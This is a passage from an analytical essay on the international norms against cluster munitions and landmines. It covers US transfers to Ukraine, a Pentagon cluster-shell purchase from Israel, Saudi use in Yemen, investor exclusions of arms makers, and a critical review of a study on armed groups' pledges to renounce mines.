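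Germany was in the most difficult position. In July 2024 the broadcaster NDR revealed that some of the shells had come from an American army depot at Miesau in western Germany and had travelled to Ukraine through Germany and Poland. Poland has not joined the convention, but Germany has, and members may not help anyone transfer cluster munitions. Norway and Britain had no American cluster munitions left on their soil by then, but Germany still did, and its government's stated concern did not stop them from being sent to Ukraine.

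In July 2025 Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, tried to close the gap in the law by proposing to bar the use of defence funds to export or sell cluster munitions. The House Armed Services Committee rejected their amendment by 42 votes to 15.

### A new shell from Israel

In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract with Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, for a 155mm cluster shell called the XM1208. The Intercept, which disclosed the deal in February 2026, calls it the Pentagon's largest purchase of weapons from an Israeli company in a federal database covering 18 years. The first order is worth about $210 million. According to HigherGov's *Indefinite Delivery Contract W15QKN25D0031*, a record of the award, the army can place further orders until September 2029, up to a total of $829 million.

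The Israeli company IMI Systems developed the shell as the M999 after the outcry over Lebanon, promising less harm to civilians. Elbit Systems, a private Israeli firm, bought IMI in 2018 and came under pressure from investors in countries that had joined the convention. In 2020 it confirmed that it had stopped making the M999 "as well as all other munitions that are prohibited" by the convention. The pressure on Elbit succeeded, but production moved to Tomer, a company with no private investors that Israel had set up in 2018 without any such restriction. The US Army adopted the M999 under its new name.

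The XM1208 releases nine submunitions, compared with 72 in the shells sent to Ukraine. Each of the nine bursts in the air and throws out 1,200 pieces of tungsten. A hundred shells would scatter 900 submunitions and leave nine duds at a failure rate of 1 percent, or 90 at the rate of about 10 percent that researchers found for the M85 in Lebanon. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using fewer submunitions, and would remain even if the fuses failed much more often than promised. The army says the shell has passed all its required tests, including those for the cluster munition policy. Nobody has published a failure rate from combat.

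The M999 carries nine submunitions, which is few enough for the convention's exemption, but the exemption also requires each submunition to engage a single target object. The M999's submunitions spray fragments over an area, so they do not appear to meet that requirement, and Elbit itself treated the weapon as prohibited.

In a joint appeal published by the Friends Committee on National Legislation (2026), more than twenty organisations asked Congress to oppose the purchase. Human Rights Watch argued in *US: Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026) that the United States had benefited from the stigma against these weapons and was now weakening it. Three months after signing the contract, the United States voted against the UN resolution on cluster munitions. According to Handicap International, only Russia also voted against it.

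So far the manufacturing work is in Israel. Researchers have found no new production in the United States, but the Cluster Munition Coalition reports that they have found signs the country intends to resume it. The contract also pays for "americanization" of the shell's technical data, which presumably means adapting the designs so that American factories could make the shell.

### Türkiye's old stocks

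In August 2026 the State Department told Congress that it was prepared to let Türkiye send Ukraine American-designed cluster munitions. Türkiye needed permission because it had obtained or made them under American licences. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) lists 70 ballistic missiles, 2,524 rockets and 47,000 artillery shells, together containing more than 10 million submunitions. The deal also includes 12 rocket launchers and is worth $256 million.

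The artillery shells alone contain 8.46 million submunitions of the same family as those in the shells Biden sent. If Ukraine fired all the shells and the submunitions failed at the historical rates of 6 to 14 percent, they would leave about 500,000 to 1.2 million duds. UN deminers' highest estimate of the duds in southern Lebanon in 2006 was a million. American forces stopped using these artillery shells in 1994, when they retired the guns that fired them.

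The State Department said that Türkiye wanted to save money on old equipment and that Ukraine needed the firepower. It also pointed out that Ukraine already had munitions of the same or a very similar type. The United States had sent those munitions under earlier exceptions, which had therefore become part of the case for another. Human Rights Watch has urged the convention's members to condemn such transfers. It is not publicly known whether Donald Trump has made the same determination that Biden used to bypass the moratorium.

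Congress had until 18 August to object and was in recess throughout, as Military Periscope's *Turkey Plans Heavy Artillery and Missile Transfer to Ukraine* (2026) noted. The deadline passed without a formal objection. Ukraine's ambassador in Ankara said afterwards that the two countries were still negotiating, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ankara 'incompetence' exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*.

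The shipment is supposed to go through a Turkish state manufacturer and two American companies. Bianet's *Turkey plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, US Congress records show* names the American companies as Pansophico and Patriot Defense Group. Handicap International says a Bulgarian company is also involved. Bulgaria belongs to the convention, so its government would have to explain why a company under its jurisdiction was helping to move cluster munitions.

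### Accusations over Iran

On 17 March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, condemned Iran for firing cluster munitions at Israel and called them an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition". In *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the wording but noted that it contradicted US policy. The laws of war forbid weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so if Cooper was right about the whole type, the United States could not lawfully use its own stockpile. He probably meant only to discredit Iran, but he evidently expected his audience to find the charge damaging.

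Iran has made the same charge against the United States. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, accused the US of hitting the southern city of Lamerd on 1 March with cluster missiles made by Lockheed, according to *US tested Lockheed cluster missiles on Iranian civilians, Baghaei says* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. The Monitor has looked into reports that Israel, the United States or both used cluster munitions in Iran, but could not verify any of them.

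Independent evidence about Lamerd points to a different weapon. Stephen (2026), in *How America's new 'precision' missile appears to have left a deadly trail*, describes an investigation by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties. It attributes the deaths to tungsten pellets from a new American missile and questions an American denial. A warhead that throws out solid pellets can kill people over a wide area, but it is a cluster munition under the convention only if it releases explosive submunitions. The American canisters that apparently scattered anti-vehicle mines near Shiraz that month do not count either, because the convention excludes mines, although news reports often call such canisters cluster bombs.

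The last confirmed American use therefore remains the strike in Yemen. That could change if somebody identifies American submunitions in Iran.

### Why the record differs from that on mines

American practice has followed a similar course with both weapons, but cluster munitions have lagged behind:

| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last large-scale American use | 1991 | 2003 |
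| Latest reported use | One mine, 2002 | One strike, 2009 |
| Export limits | All types, since 1992 | Less reliable types, since 2009 |
| First sent to Ukraine | Late 2024 | July 2023 |
| Last bought or funded before 2025 | 1997 | 2007 |
| Purchases since then | Allowed, none known | $210 million ordered |

Military value is the best-supported explanation. The Pentagon went almost thirty years without buying an anti-personnel mine, but it was unwilling to go without cluster shells even for the few years it would have taken to field a replacement. The army has budgeted more than $600 million for 2022 to 2029 to develop successors to its old 155mm shells, and the one it chose is another cluster munition. US aid to Ukraine is weaker evidence for the same explanation. Ukraine received cluster shells more than a year before mines, but in 2023 it was short of artillery ammunition, and Russian infantry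 attacks became the more urgent problem later.

The cluster convention's smaller membership also mattered because of the particular countries it lacked. Türkiye has joined only the Ottawa Treaty. If it had joined both, it would have had to destroy its cluster munitions and would probably have had none to offer Ukraine in 2026. Poland's absence made it easier to ship the American shells across its territory. But Germany's membership did not stop the shipments, so more members would have helped only if they had been willing to refuse them.

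There is little sign that a campaign's length by itself affected US policy. Congress suspended mine exports in the same month that the campaign against mines formally began. The Cluster Munition Coalition had existed for more than five years before the 2009 moratorium on cluster munition exports. Three decades of campaigning against mines did not prevent Biden from sending mines to Ukraine.

The Pentagon's existing stockpiles may have mattered more. The Pentagon answered both proposed bans with a technical standard, requiring mines to destroy themselves and submunitions to explode at least 99 percent of the time. It could easily give up persistent mines because it had plenty of self-destructing ones. But most of its cluster munitions failed the other standard, so it dropped the deadline rather than give up most of its stock. If the XM1208 performs as promised and arrives in large numbers,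 the Pentagon could enforce the 1 percent limit on duds without running short of cluster munitions. It would then have a cluster munition that was easier to defend in public, and less reason to give up the weapon altogether.

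## Cluster bombs in Yemen and the companies that stopped making them

Between May and December 2016, the United States stopped delivering cluster bombs to Saudi Arabia, their American manufacturer announced it would end production, and the Saudi-led coalition fighting in Yemen promised not to use an older British model again. The cluster convention did not require any of these steps, because neither Saudi Arabia nor the United States belongs to it.

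The Saudi-led coalition began bombing Yemen in March 2015, after Houthi forces drove out the government. The Cluster Munition Coalition counts at least 23 cluster munition attacks by the Saudi-led coalition between 2015 and 2017. These attacks involved at least seven types of cluster munition, some dropped from aircraft and some fired from the ground. By May 2016 Human Rights Watch (2016) had researched 16 attacks, which killed at least 19 civilians and wounded at least 66. Saudi officials denied using the weapons.

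### The American bomb

One of the seven types was the CBU-105, which Textron, an American company that also makes Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters, sold as the Sensor Fuzed Weapon. The convention bans it, but American export rules allowed its sale because it supposedly failed less than 1 percent of the time, provided the buyer did not use it in civilian areas. The United States announced sales to India, Oman, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, according to the Arms Control Association's *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production*. The first documented use of the bomb by one of these buyers was in Yemen.

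Researchers could trace the remnants because the casings carried labels. Human Rights Watch photographed one marked as made by Textron in Massachusetts in July 2012. After an attack on a cement factory's quarry in February 2016, investigators found a canister that had failed, with two submunitions still attached. One canister cannot establish a failure rate, but it gave critics reason to doubt the 1 percent claim and the Saudi assurances about civilians.

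On 27 May 2016 the United States suspended deliveries of the bomb to Saudi Arabia because of concern about its use in or near civilian areas, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production*. Human Rights Watch thought civilian suffering may have moved officials, but they were probably also worried about the apparent breach of American export law. On 16 June the House of Representatives voted 216 to 204 against a proposal to put the suspension into law, which 40 Republicans supported. The proposal would have passed if seven of its opponents had voted for it.

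Textron's board decided on 30 August to stop making the bomb. Textron's *Form 8-K* (2016), a filing to the American financial regulator, gave "reduced orders" as the reason. The company said that it had relied on foreign customers for sales, and that the "current political environment" had made it difficult to get the approval each sale needed from the administration and Congress. ARY News' *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production* (2016) reported that a company spokesman still defended the product as a "smart, reliable" weapon that complied with American policy and law.

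Defense Daily's *Textron to Take Restructuring Charge, Stop Production of Sensor Fuzed Weapon* attributed a charge of up to $140 million largely to this decision. But the charge covered restructuring at several Textron businesses, including one that makes lawnmowers, and the company did not say how much of it came from ending production of the bomb.

Human Rights Watch said the convention's existence was crucial to Textron's decision, "even if Textron will never admit it". Textron gave its own explanation in a filing, which deserves more weight than a press release because American companies can face legal action for misleading investors in such filings. The two accounts are compatible. The Pentagon was no longer buying cluster munitions, so Textron depended on exports, and by the summer of 2016 the officials and legislators who approved exports had seen the evidence from Yemen. Campaigners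 used the treaty to argue against a weapon that American policy allowed. They would probably have found it harder to end production if the US Air Force had still been ordering the bomb.

Campaigners also count a second American company, Orbital ATK, among their successes. It made a rocket motor solely for the CBU-105's canisters and had no weapon left to supply it for once Textron stopped, so the two exits are better counted as one decision.

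### The British bomb

In May 2016 Amnesty International reported that the Saudi-led coalition had also dropped a BL-755, a cluster bomb made in Britain in the 1970s. Britain had since joined the convention and had supplied no cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia since 1989. Ministers at first doubted the report and suggested that the bomb might be left over from an earlier war. Amnesty International UK replied that no coalition member was known to have bombed that part of Yemen in an earlier conflict. A farmer's relatives had photographed the bomb in his fields on 18 and 19 January 2016, with unexploded bomblets scattered around it.

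After investigating for months, the Saudi-led coalition confirmed on 19 December that it had dropped a "limited number" of BL-755s. Just Security's *Saudi Arabia Finally Admits to Using Cluster Bombs in Yemen* (2016) pointed out that the admission followed a series of denials. The coalition argued that it had hit a legitimate military target and that the attack was lawful because its members had not joined the convention. Saudi Arabia nevertheless promised not to use the BL-755 again.

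British Defence Secretary Michael Fallon overstated Saudi Arabia's promise. In his prepared statement to the House of Commons, recorded in Hansard (2016), he correctly described it as covering BL-755s. Minutes later he welcomed an announcement that the Saudis would "no longer use cluster munitions". When another member asked about the remaining stocks, he returned to the narrower promise that Saudi Arabia would not use those supplied by Britain. The director of the Cluster Munition Coalition, in *Saudi-led coalition ends use of UK-made cluster bombs in Yemen* (2016), called the decision important but insufficient and asked for an end to the use of all cluster munitions.

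Saudi Arabia gave up very little by renouncing the BL-755, since its stock was decades old and it had other cluster munitions. One member of Parliament asked Fallon why the Saudis had used British bombs when they presumably knew this would embarrass the British government. The Saudis renounced only the type that caused trouble for Britain, an ally whose aircraft and political support they needed. This suggests they were more concerned about their relationship with Britain than ashamed of using cluster munitions in general. Britain did not threaten to stop selling them other weapons, and Fallon told the Commons that there was nothing to gain from shunning Saudi Arabia.

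The Monitor last recorded a cluster munition attack by the Saudi-led coalition in 2017, although the bombing of Yemen went on for years. Criticism may have contributed to the change, but no Saudi official has publicly explained it, and later attacks may have gone unrecorded. Fallon also said in 2016 that Saudi Arabia was considering joining the convention, but it still had not joined nine years later.

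### How investors exclude a company

By then campaigners had spent years trying to reach weapons manufacturers through their shareholders and banks. Norway's state pension fund, which invests the country's oil revenue abroad, was an early and influential example. In 2001 the government set up a council of legal advisers to check whether the fund's investments conflicted with Norway's treaty obligations. A year later the fund excluded Singapore Technologies Engineering, a government-linked arms company, for making anti-personnel mines, according to Etikkrådet's *Tilrådning om å oppheve utelukkelsen av selskapet Singapore Technologies Engineering Ltd* (2015). Etikkrådet, the Council on Ethics, later took over the advisers' work.

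The Council on Ethics looks for evidence that a company makes a prohibited weapon, asks the company about it, and then recommends whether to exclude the company. The finance ministry used to make the decision, but the central bank, Norges Bank, now does. After an exclusion, the fund sells its holding and publishes the company's name. The Council later reviews the case and can recommend readmission if the company has stopped making the weapon.

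The cluster convention changed which companies the Council on Ethics considered unacceptable. In 2005 the Council had exempted certain types of cluster munition. After governments adopted the convention, the Council switched to the treaty's stricter definition and found that Textron's bomb counted as a cluster munition. The fund then sold $36 million of Textron shares, as *Defense Stocks and Ethics (Norway)* reported. This was less than 0.01 percent of the fund's $380 billion.

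The Council on Ethics has since recommended readmitting several companies, among them Thales, L-3, Raytheon and General Dynamics. Norges Bank's *Decision to revoke exclusion of company from the Government Pension Fund Global* explains that the fund readmitted Raytheon after the company confirmed that it no longer had any part in producing cluster munitions. Lockheed Martin and Alliant Techsystems, which later became Orbital ATK, also gave up cluster munitions, but the fund kept them out because they made key components for nuclear weapons, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Weapons producers remain excluded from the Government (Norway)*.

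Norway's exclusions rest on the fund's own guidelines. Eleven other members of the convention prohibit investment in cluster munitions by law:

| Year of the law | Country |
| --- | --- |
| 2007 | Belgium |
| 2008 | Ireland |
| 2009 | Luxembourg, New Zealand |
| 2012 | Samoa |
| 2013 | Liechtenstein, Netherlands, Switzerland |
| 2014 | Saint Kitts and Nevis |
| 2015 | Spain |
| 2021 | Italy |

At least 38 governments that have joined or signed the convention believe that its ban on assisting production already covers investment. Germany, Japan and Sweden have taken the opposite view.

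The Dutch peace organisation PAX gave banks and funds a list of companies that made cluster munitions or key components. It then searched for institutions that had lent to these companies, helped them sell shares and bonds, or owned those shares or bonds. To come off the list, a company generally had to state publicly that it had stopped production, and PAX had to find no evidence that it had continued.

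BankTrack, a group that monitors banks, reported that in 2013 PAX found 139 institutions with more than $24 billion invested in seven producers of cluster munitions. This included at least $2.3 billion in loans, $6.1 billion in investment banking services, and $16 billion in shares and bonds. Three years later PAX counted 49 institutions with about $12.4 billion in Textron alone, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions*. These figures show how many investors campaigners could approach, but not how much money went to cluster bombs, because they cover investment in each company as a whole. Most of the Textron money financed aircraft, vehicles and other products.

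### Singapore and South Korea

In November 2015 the chief executive of Singapore Technologies Engineering wrote to PAX that the company no longer designed, made or sold anti-personnel mines or cluster munitions. He said the decision was partly due to frequent questions from investors. The Council on Ethics recommended readmitting the company the following month, thirteen years after the fund excluded it.

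Singapore's government had not changed its mind about either weapon. It considers a ban on cluster munitions counterproductive and has kept its stocks, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*. But Singapore had exported no cluster munitions since 2008, and the company had said in 2010 that it did not make either weapon for export, so only Singapore's own forces could have been buying. The company therefore probably gave up a small business to end a recurring problem with its shareholders. Stigma still affected a firm with close ties to a government outside both treaties.

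Hanwha, a South Korean conglomerate, had much more to give up. It had made 42,800 extended-range artillery shells with submunitions, according to a 2012 government figure cited in Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Korea, Republic of*. Norway's fund excluded Hanwha in 2007. The company said that year its only customer was the South Korean government, and it stayed in the business for another thirteen years.

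By 2020 the Hanwha group was selling other weapons abroad and expanding in solar power. That July it announced that it would move its cluster munition business into a new company, Korea Defense Industry (KDI). Hwang reported in *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Spins Off Dispersed Munitions Business in Defense Sector* that Hanwha expected the move to resolve uncertainty over international safety and environmental standards and raise its brand value. Hanwha first planned to keep KDI as a subsidiary but reportedly decided to sell it because of disadvantages in overseas business. Hwang also reported in *Kim Dong-kwan Accelerates ESG Management* that Hanwha's solar affiliate had sought business with Dutch financial firms in 2018 and then halted the effort. The Netherlands had outlawed investment in cluster munitions in 2013.

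The buyer was a company set up mainly by the employees who were moving to KDI. Park's *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Sells Stake in Cluster Munitions Business (Comprehensive)* reports that it paid 7.8 billion won (about $7 million) for 78 percent of the shares, and that Hanwha set aside the rest for the transferring staff. Norges Bank readmitted Hanwha in September 2021. The Council on Ethics' *Hanwha Corp* (2021) explains that production had ceased, which was true of Hanwha itself.

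KDI continued the work. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero to Produce Cheonmu Guided Missiles in Poland* reported that KDI had developed a new cluster rocket for Chunmoo, a launcher made by Hanwha Aerospace, another company in the group. KDI also exhibited a new artillery-delivered anti-personnel mine in 2024. South Korea's defence ministry confirmed that a contractor made cluster munitions that year but would not describe them. Komachine's *Korea Defense Industry*, a company profile on a trade website, claims that KDI's revenue rose 44 percent in 2024, but cluster munitions may not explain the increase because KDI had bought a sonar business the year before.

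The Norwegian fund's rules kept Norway's money out of prohibited weapons, as intended. Campaigners wanted the production itself to end, but Hanwha met the fund's requirements by selling the business to buyers who would keep it running.

### What the money did

In South Korea and Israel, another company took over the work:

| Company | Exit | What the company cited | Later production in the country |
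| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore Technologies Engineering | 2015 | Questions from investors | None reported |
| Textron, United States | 2016 | Few orders, difficulty getting export approval | None found, though the Pentagon has ordered shells from Israel |
| Hanwha, South Korea | 2020 | International standards, brand value | Continued at KDI |
| Elbit Systems, Israel | Confirmed in 2020 | The convention's prohibitions | Resumed at state-owned Tomer |

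Lost orders best explain Textron's exit. The pressure reached the company through its customers and the politicians who controlled its exports, and Textron did not mention investors in its filing. Norway had sold its shares seven years before the exit, but PAX still found dozens of institutions invested in the company.

The effect of exclusion on the cost of capital is harder to see. When a fund sells shares, another investor buys them and the company loses no cash. The company suffers only if so many investors stay away that it has to accept a lower price for new shares or pay more to borrow. About two thirds of the money PAX counted in 2013 was in shares and bonds that institutions owned or managed. A bank that refuses a new loan puts more direct pressure on a company than a fund that sells existing shares, but another bank may lend instead. The companies' explanations for leaving are not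 enough to measure the effect. A study would have to compare excluded companies with similar ones that investors had kept, and allow for other changes in their business.

Reputation seems to have mattered most in Singapore and South Korea. Singapore Technologies Engineering was tired of answering questions, and Hanwha wanted foreign investment and customers for its other businesses. Cluster munitions were a small part of both large companies, so even a modest loss elsewhere could outweigh the profit from them. Hanwha's solar affiliate halted its efforts with Dutch financial firms, which is the closest thing to evidence that a national investment ban had an effect, though the affiliate's reason is not on record.

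### Producers with little to lose

A company that makes little besides munitions and sells them to one government does not face that trade-off. Hanwha was in roughly that position in 2007, at least in its munitions business, and it did not stop making cluster munitions when one of the world's largest funds excluded it. KDI is closer to that position today because it was set up to make cluster munitions, its employees bought it, and its own country's army buys from it.

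State ownership can protect a producer even more. PAX's 2013 list included the Chinese state companies Norinco and China Aerospace Science and Technology, and neither appears in Stop Explosive Investments' *Arms companies that have ceased the production of cluster munitions*. Tomer, which makes the new shell for the Pentagon, has no private shareholders to object. But Singapore Technologies Engineering responded to investors despite its close government ties, because its shares were traded on the stock exchange and its government could apparently do without the production.

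Some private companies resisted too. According to Stop Explosive Investments, the South Korean missile maker LIG Nex1 never answered repeated inquiries from PAX. In 2006 the Council on Ethics recommended excluding Poongsan, another South Korean company, and has not listed a recommendation to readmit it. In 2024 Poongsan and KDI were reportedly receiving many inquiries about cluster munitions from Eastern Europe and the Middle East, according to BizHankook's *'Cluster Munitions,' the Forbidden Weapon in the Spotlight*.

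The war in Ukraine has increased demand for many kinds of weapons and investment in the companies that make them. PAX's *Don't Bank on the Bomb 2026* (2026) identifies 301 financial institutions with significant exposure to makers of nuclear weapons, up from 206 a year earlier. That figure does not directly measure investment in mines or cluster munitions, where the law gives stronger protection against changes in investors' attitudes. The Cluster Munition Coalition still listed all eleven national investment bans in September 2025, and fund managers in those countries cannot lift the bans by changing their funds' policies.

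Cluster munitions were also still unwelcome at Europe's largest arms fairs. At Eurosatory in Paris in June 2024, Indian and South Korean exhibitors promoted shells and rockets with submunitions. France belongs to the convention, and the organisers closed the stands after Amnesty's French section alerted them. Poland does not belong to the convention. It has bought Chunmoo launchers and missiles from Hanwha Aerospace, which agreed in 2025 to make missiles in Poland with a Polish partner. If Poland also wanted cluster rockets for those launchers, it could order them from KDI, so Hanwha would not have to make them.

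## Armed groups that pledged not to use landmines

Rebel groups have no shareholders and cannot join the Ottawa Treaty, which is open only to states. Treaty members must make mine use a crime, but this adds little to the penalties rebels already face for taking up arms. Since 2000, dozens of armed groups have nevertheless promised in writing not to use anti-personnel mines. The main statistical study of these promises suggests that they worked, though the data are limited. Armed groups as a whole still lay mines in more countries than governments do.

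### The Deed of Commitment

Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation that negotiates with armed groups about protecting civilians, wrote the Deed of Commitment as a counterpart to the treaty. According to *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, by Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, a group that signs gives up producing, using and transferring anti-personnel mines. It also agrees to help clear mines, teach civilians about the danger and accept verification missions.

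In 2011 a Geneva Call official told the researchers that these missions had not been systematic or regular. Geneva Call's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) outlines the fuller procedure that the organisation now uses. Staff combine their own monitoring with accounts from local communities, discuss the findings privately with the group, and help it plan how to fix the problems. In 2025 they completed nine full reviews and held eight private sessions, covering commitments on many subjects besides mines. Confidentiality probably keeps groups willing to talk, but a private finding does little damage to a group's reputation. The deed does, however, provide for making violations public.

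In return, a group gains standing, which matters because many rebels want foreign governments and their own population to see them as legitimate, and there are very few international commitments they can sign. Peace Science Digest's *Influencing Armed Nonstate Actors to Comply with Humanitarian Norms* asks whether a group should gain legitimacy for giving up mines while it goes on killing in other ways. Geneva Call treats accidentally legitimising armed groups as a risk to manage in Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Colombian law bars Geneva Call from direct contact with armed groups. In the Sahel, where governments increasingly treat such contact as a crime, it works from Senegal through trusted mediators.

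By the end of 2009, 41 groups had signed the landmine deed, 17 of them in Somalia. Five years later the total was 50 groups in ten countries. Geneva Call has since broadened its work, and the 15 new written commitments it obtained in 2025 covered subjects including famine, access for aid workers and the environment. Its method depends on groups having leaders who can sign and members whom outsiders can find, and an anonymous publisher of AI weights would offer neither.

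### Sudan and Colombia

The Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army, which was fighting for the south of the country, signed the deed in October 2001. Sudan's government joined the Ottawa Treaty two years later. The Geneva Call official told Gleditsch and colleagues that the movement had already stopped using mines when it signed. The deed therefore cannot have caused it to stop, but it may have made a return to mines more embarrassing and put pressure on the government.

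Sudan is an example of a selection effect. Signatories may behave better than others only because they were already keeping the promise when they signed it. The same problem makes it hard to compare treaty members with states outside the treaties.

The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) never signed Geneva Call's pledge. Geneva Call had been trying to persuade them since 2006, and in 2010 Colombia's new president, Juan Manuel Santos, asked them in his inaugural address to stop using mines. They began removing mines in 2015, as part of peace talks with the government. Those talks were about ending the whole war, so the FARC had much more to gain than a better reputation. Other groups have continued to lay mines in Colombia since the 2016 peace agreement.

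### Where armed groups still lay mines

The 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor found new use of landmines by armed groups in Myanmar, Colombia, India, Pakistan, Benin, Burkina Faso, Cameroon, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mali, Niger, Nigeria and Togo, according to the Associated Press. The previous edition listed the same thirteen countries. Ten of them belong to the Ottawa Treaty, so a government's membership does not prevent its armed opponents from obtaining and using mines.

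The African entries are the least certain. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines groups together cases of landmine use in and around the Sahel because reports are scarce, incidents seem sporadic and independent researchers have trouble getting access.

Of the thirteen countries, only India and Myanmar had groups that had signed the deed by 2009. Groups in eight other countries, including Iraq, the Philippines and Somalia, had also signed by then, and the Monitor lists no new mine use by armed groups in those eight. This is encouraging, but several of the wars there have ended or subsided, and the fighting in the Sahel mostly began after 2009.

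Six armed groups in Myanmar had signed the pledge by 2009, but both ethnic armed organisations and the newer People's Defence Forces have laid mines since the 2021 coup, according to BNI's *Myanmar records world’s highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor*. A pledge binds only the group that made it, so Geneva Call has to seek a new pledge from each new militia.

Pressure on manufacturers does not help much either, because armed groups often build their own mines. In recent years they have done so in Colombia, Egypt, Gaza, India, Myanmar and Yemen. Improvised mines set off by their victims caused 2,077 recorded casualties in 2024, more than any other type of device, compared with 1,540 from factory-made anti-personnel mines.

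### A game between a government and rebels

To find out whether the deed changes behaviour, Gleditsch and colleagues began with a mathematical game. Earlier research had mostly studied governments and rebels separately, but each side may sign partly because of what it expects the other to do. The game has four steps:

1. The government decides whether to join the Ottawa Treaty.
2. The rebels see that decision and choose whether to sign the deed.
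3. If only the rebels have signed, the government gets a second chance to join.
4. Each side that has signed decides whether to keep its promise, without knowing what the other will do.

A government gains some reputation, *r*, if it joins first. It gains nothing if it joins after the rebels, and it loses 2*r* if the rebels sign and it never does. A side that gives up mines loses some military strength, *w*, and its enemy gains the same amount. A side that signs but keeps using mines avoids this loss but incurs a penalty, *c*, for being caught. For "nice" players, *c* is 2*w*, so they comply. For "mean" players, *c* is only half of *w*, so they cheat. Neither side knows which type the other is.

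In this game, rebels sign only to get the government to join. Once it has joined, they have no reason to sign, because they already benefit from any mines the government gives up and signing would only leave them worse off.

Suppose the government would lose 10 by giving up mines and the rebels would lose 8, *r* is 6, and each side sees a 90 percent chance that the other would comply. If the government holds back and the rebels sign, the government would lose 12 in reputation by refusing to follow. It would lose at most 10 by joining, so it joins. Rebels who mean to comply can predict this. They lose 8 but can expect 9 in return (90 percent of 10), so they sign. The government also does better by waiting, because it forgoes the 6 for going first but can expect 7.2 from the rebels' restraint (90 percent of 8).

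The main text of the authors' manuscript swaps the penalties for the two types, and then says that a government will hold back when it thinks the rebels would cheat. The payoffs and proofs imply the opposite. Some of the study's hypotheses about who signs seem to be based on this mistake, but its estimates of who used mines do not depend on it.

The order in which groups signed fits the game fairly well. Of the 41 signatories, 36 signed while their government was still outside the treaty. The other five, in Burundi, the Philippines and Turkey, signed after their government had joined, which should never happen in the game. But by 2009 only two governments, those of Iraq and Sudan, had joined the treaty after their rebels signed. Iraq joined after an invasion replaced its government, so it is a poor example of rebels shaming a government into signing.

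### Testing the promises

Gleditsch and colleagues then assembled data on governments paired with the armed groups they had fought, in about twenty countries where Geneva Call was active. The data start between 2000 and 2006, depending on the region, and end in 2009. To be included, a group had to have fought in a conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in at least one year since 1989, and to remain politically active with an armed wing. These criteria excluded some signatories, usually small organisations and splinter groups.

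The measure of mine use is crude. It records only whether a government or group used any landmines or improvised explosive devices in a given year, according to a database kept by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute. It therefore includes bombs that a fighter sets off by remote control, which the Ottawa Treaty allows. A group that replaced all its mines with remote-controlled roadside bombs would have kept its promise but would still count as a user. The researchers knew this but considered the database more systematic than Landmine Monitor.

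They first compared signatories with non-signatories, allowing for factors such as earlier mine use and whether fighting was under way. To correct for selection effects, they then estimated the decisions to sign and the use of mines together, so that hidden factors could influence both. In the table, a negative number means mine use was less likely, and the standard error in brackets shows the uncertainty.

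| Signature and whose mine use it might affect | Simple model | With the choice to sign modelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government joined the treaty: its own use | −0.647 (0.230) | −0.547 (0.440) |
| Group signed the deed: its own use | 0.042 (0.305) | −1.015 (0.466) |
| Government joined the treaty: the group's use | 0.507 (0.138) | 0.804 (0.343) |
| Group signed the deed: the government's use | 0.283 (0.327) | −0.185 (0.436) |

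For an actor that would otherwise have had an even chance of using mines in a given year, a coefficient of −0.647 reduces that chance to about 26 percent, and one of −1.015 reduces it to about 16 percent.

In the simple model, governments that had joined the treaty used mines less. After the correction, this effect is no longer statistically significant, but the estimate changed little, from −0.647 to −0.547, while its standard error nearly doubled. The corrected result is compatible with either a large restraining effect or none, so the study leaves open whether the treaty restrained its own members. The researchers go further than this result supports when they conclude that the effect disappears because governments that did not use mines were more likely to join in the first place. So does Peace Science Digest, which reports that joining had no independent effect.

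For armed groups, the correction worked the other way. Signatories at first looked no different from other groups, but the corrected model shows a strong restraining effect. The likely reason is that Geneva Call mostly approached groups that had used mines. A heavy user that signs and cuts back may end up looking much like a group that never had much interest in mines, so a simple comparison will miss the change. The model provides weak evidence that unmeasured factors which made a group more likely to sign also made it more likely to use mines. The Sudanese movement, which had stopped using mines before it signed, was apparently not typical.

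There are several reasons not to rely heavily on this result. The data include only 13 signings. The correction also requires a factor that affects whether a group signs but does not otherwise affect whether it uses mines. One factor the researchers used, the number of civilians the government had killed, could easily affect how rebels fight. Including remote-controlled bombs probably makes a real effect harder to detect, but it also means the drop may partly reflect signatories using fewer explosives of every kind. The main results mostly held up when the researchers left out Somalia or looked only at groups that Geneva Call had contacted.

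The researchers suggest that signing may matter more to rebels because it offers a rare chance at formal international recognition, or because rebels are more vulnerable to monitoring. The first explanation is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with their game-theoretic model, in which rebels gain no reputation by signing.

Groups were also more likely to use mines if their government had joined the treaty, and this result held after the correction. It may reflect the wars these governments were fighting more than any effect of the treaty. Colombia, for instance, joined in 2000 while fighting rebels who relied heavily on homemade explosives. Even so, the result does not support the hope that rebels will copy a government's restraint.

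Geneva Call has more recent survey results, though not about mines specifically. In Sudan's Blue Nile state, where it trained armed groups and arranged meetings between them and residents in 2025, the average rating people gave their own safety rose from 2.5 to 4.1 out of 5. Without a comparison to similar places where Geneva Call was not active, it is hard to know how much of the improvement the programme caused.

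### Reputation or the passage of time

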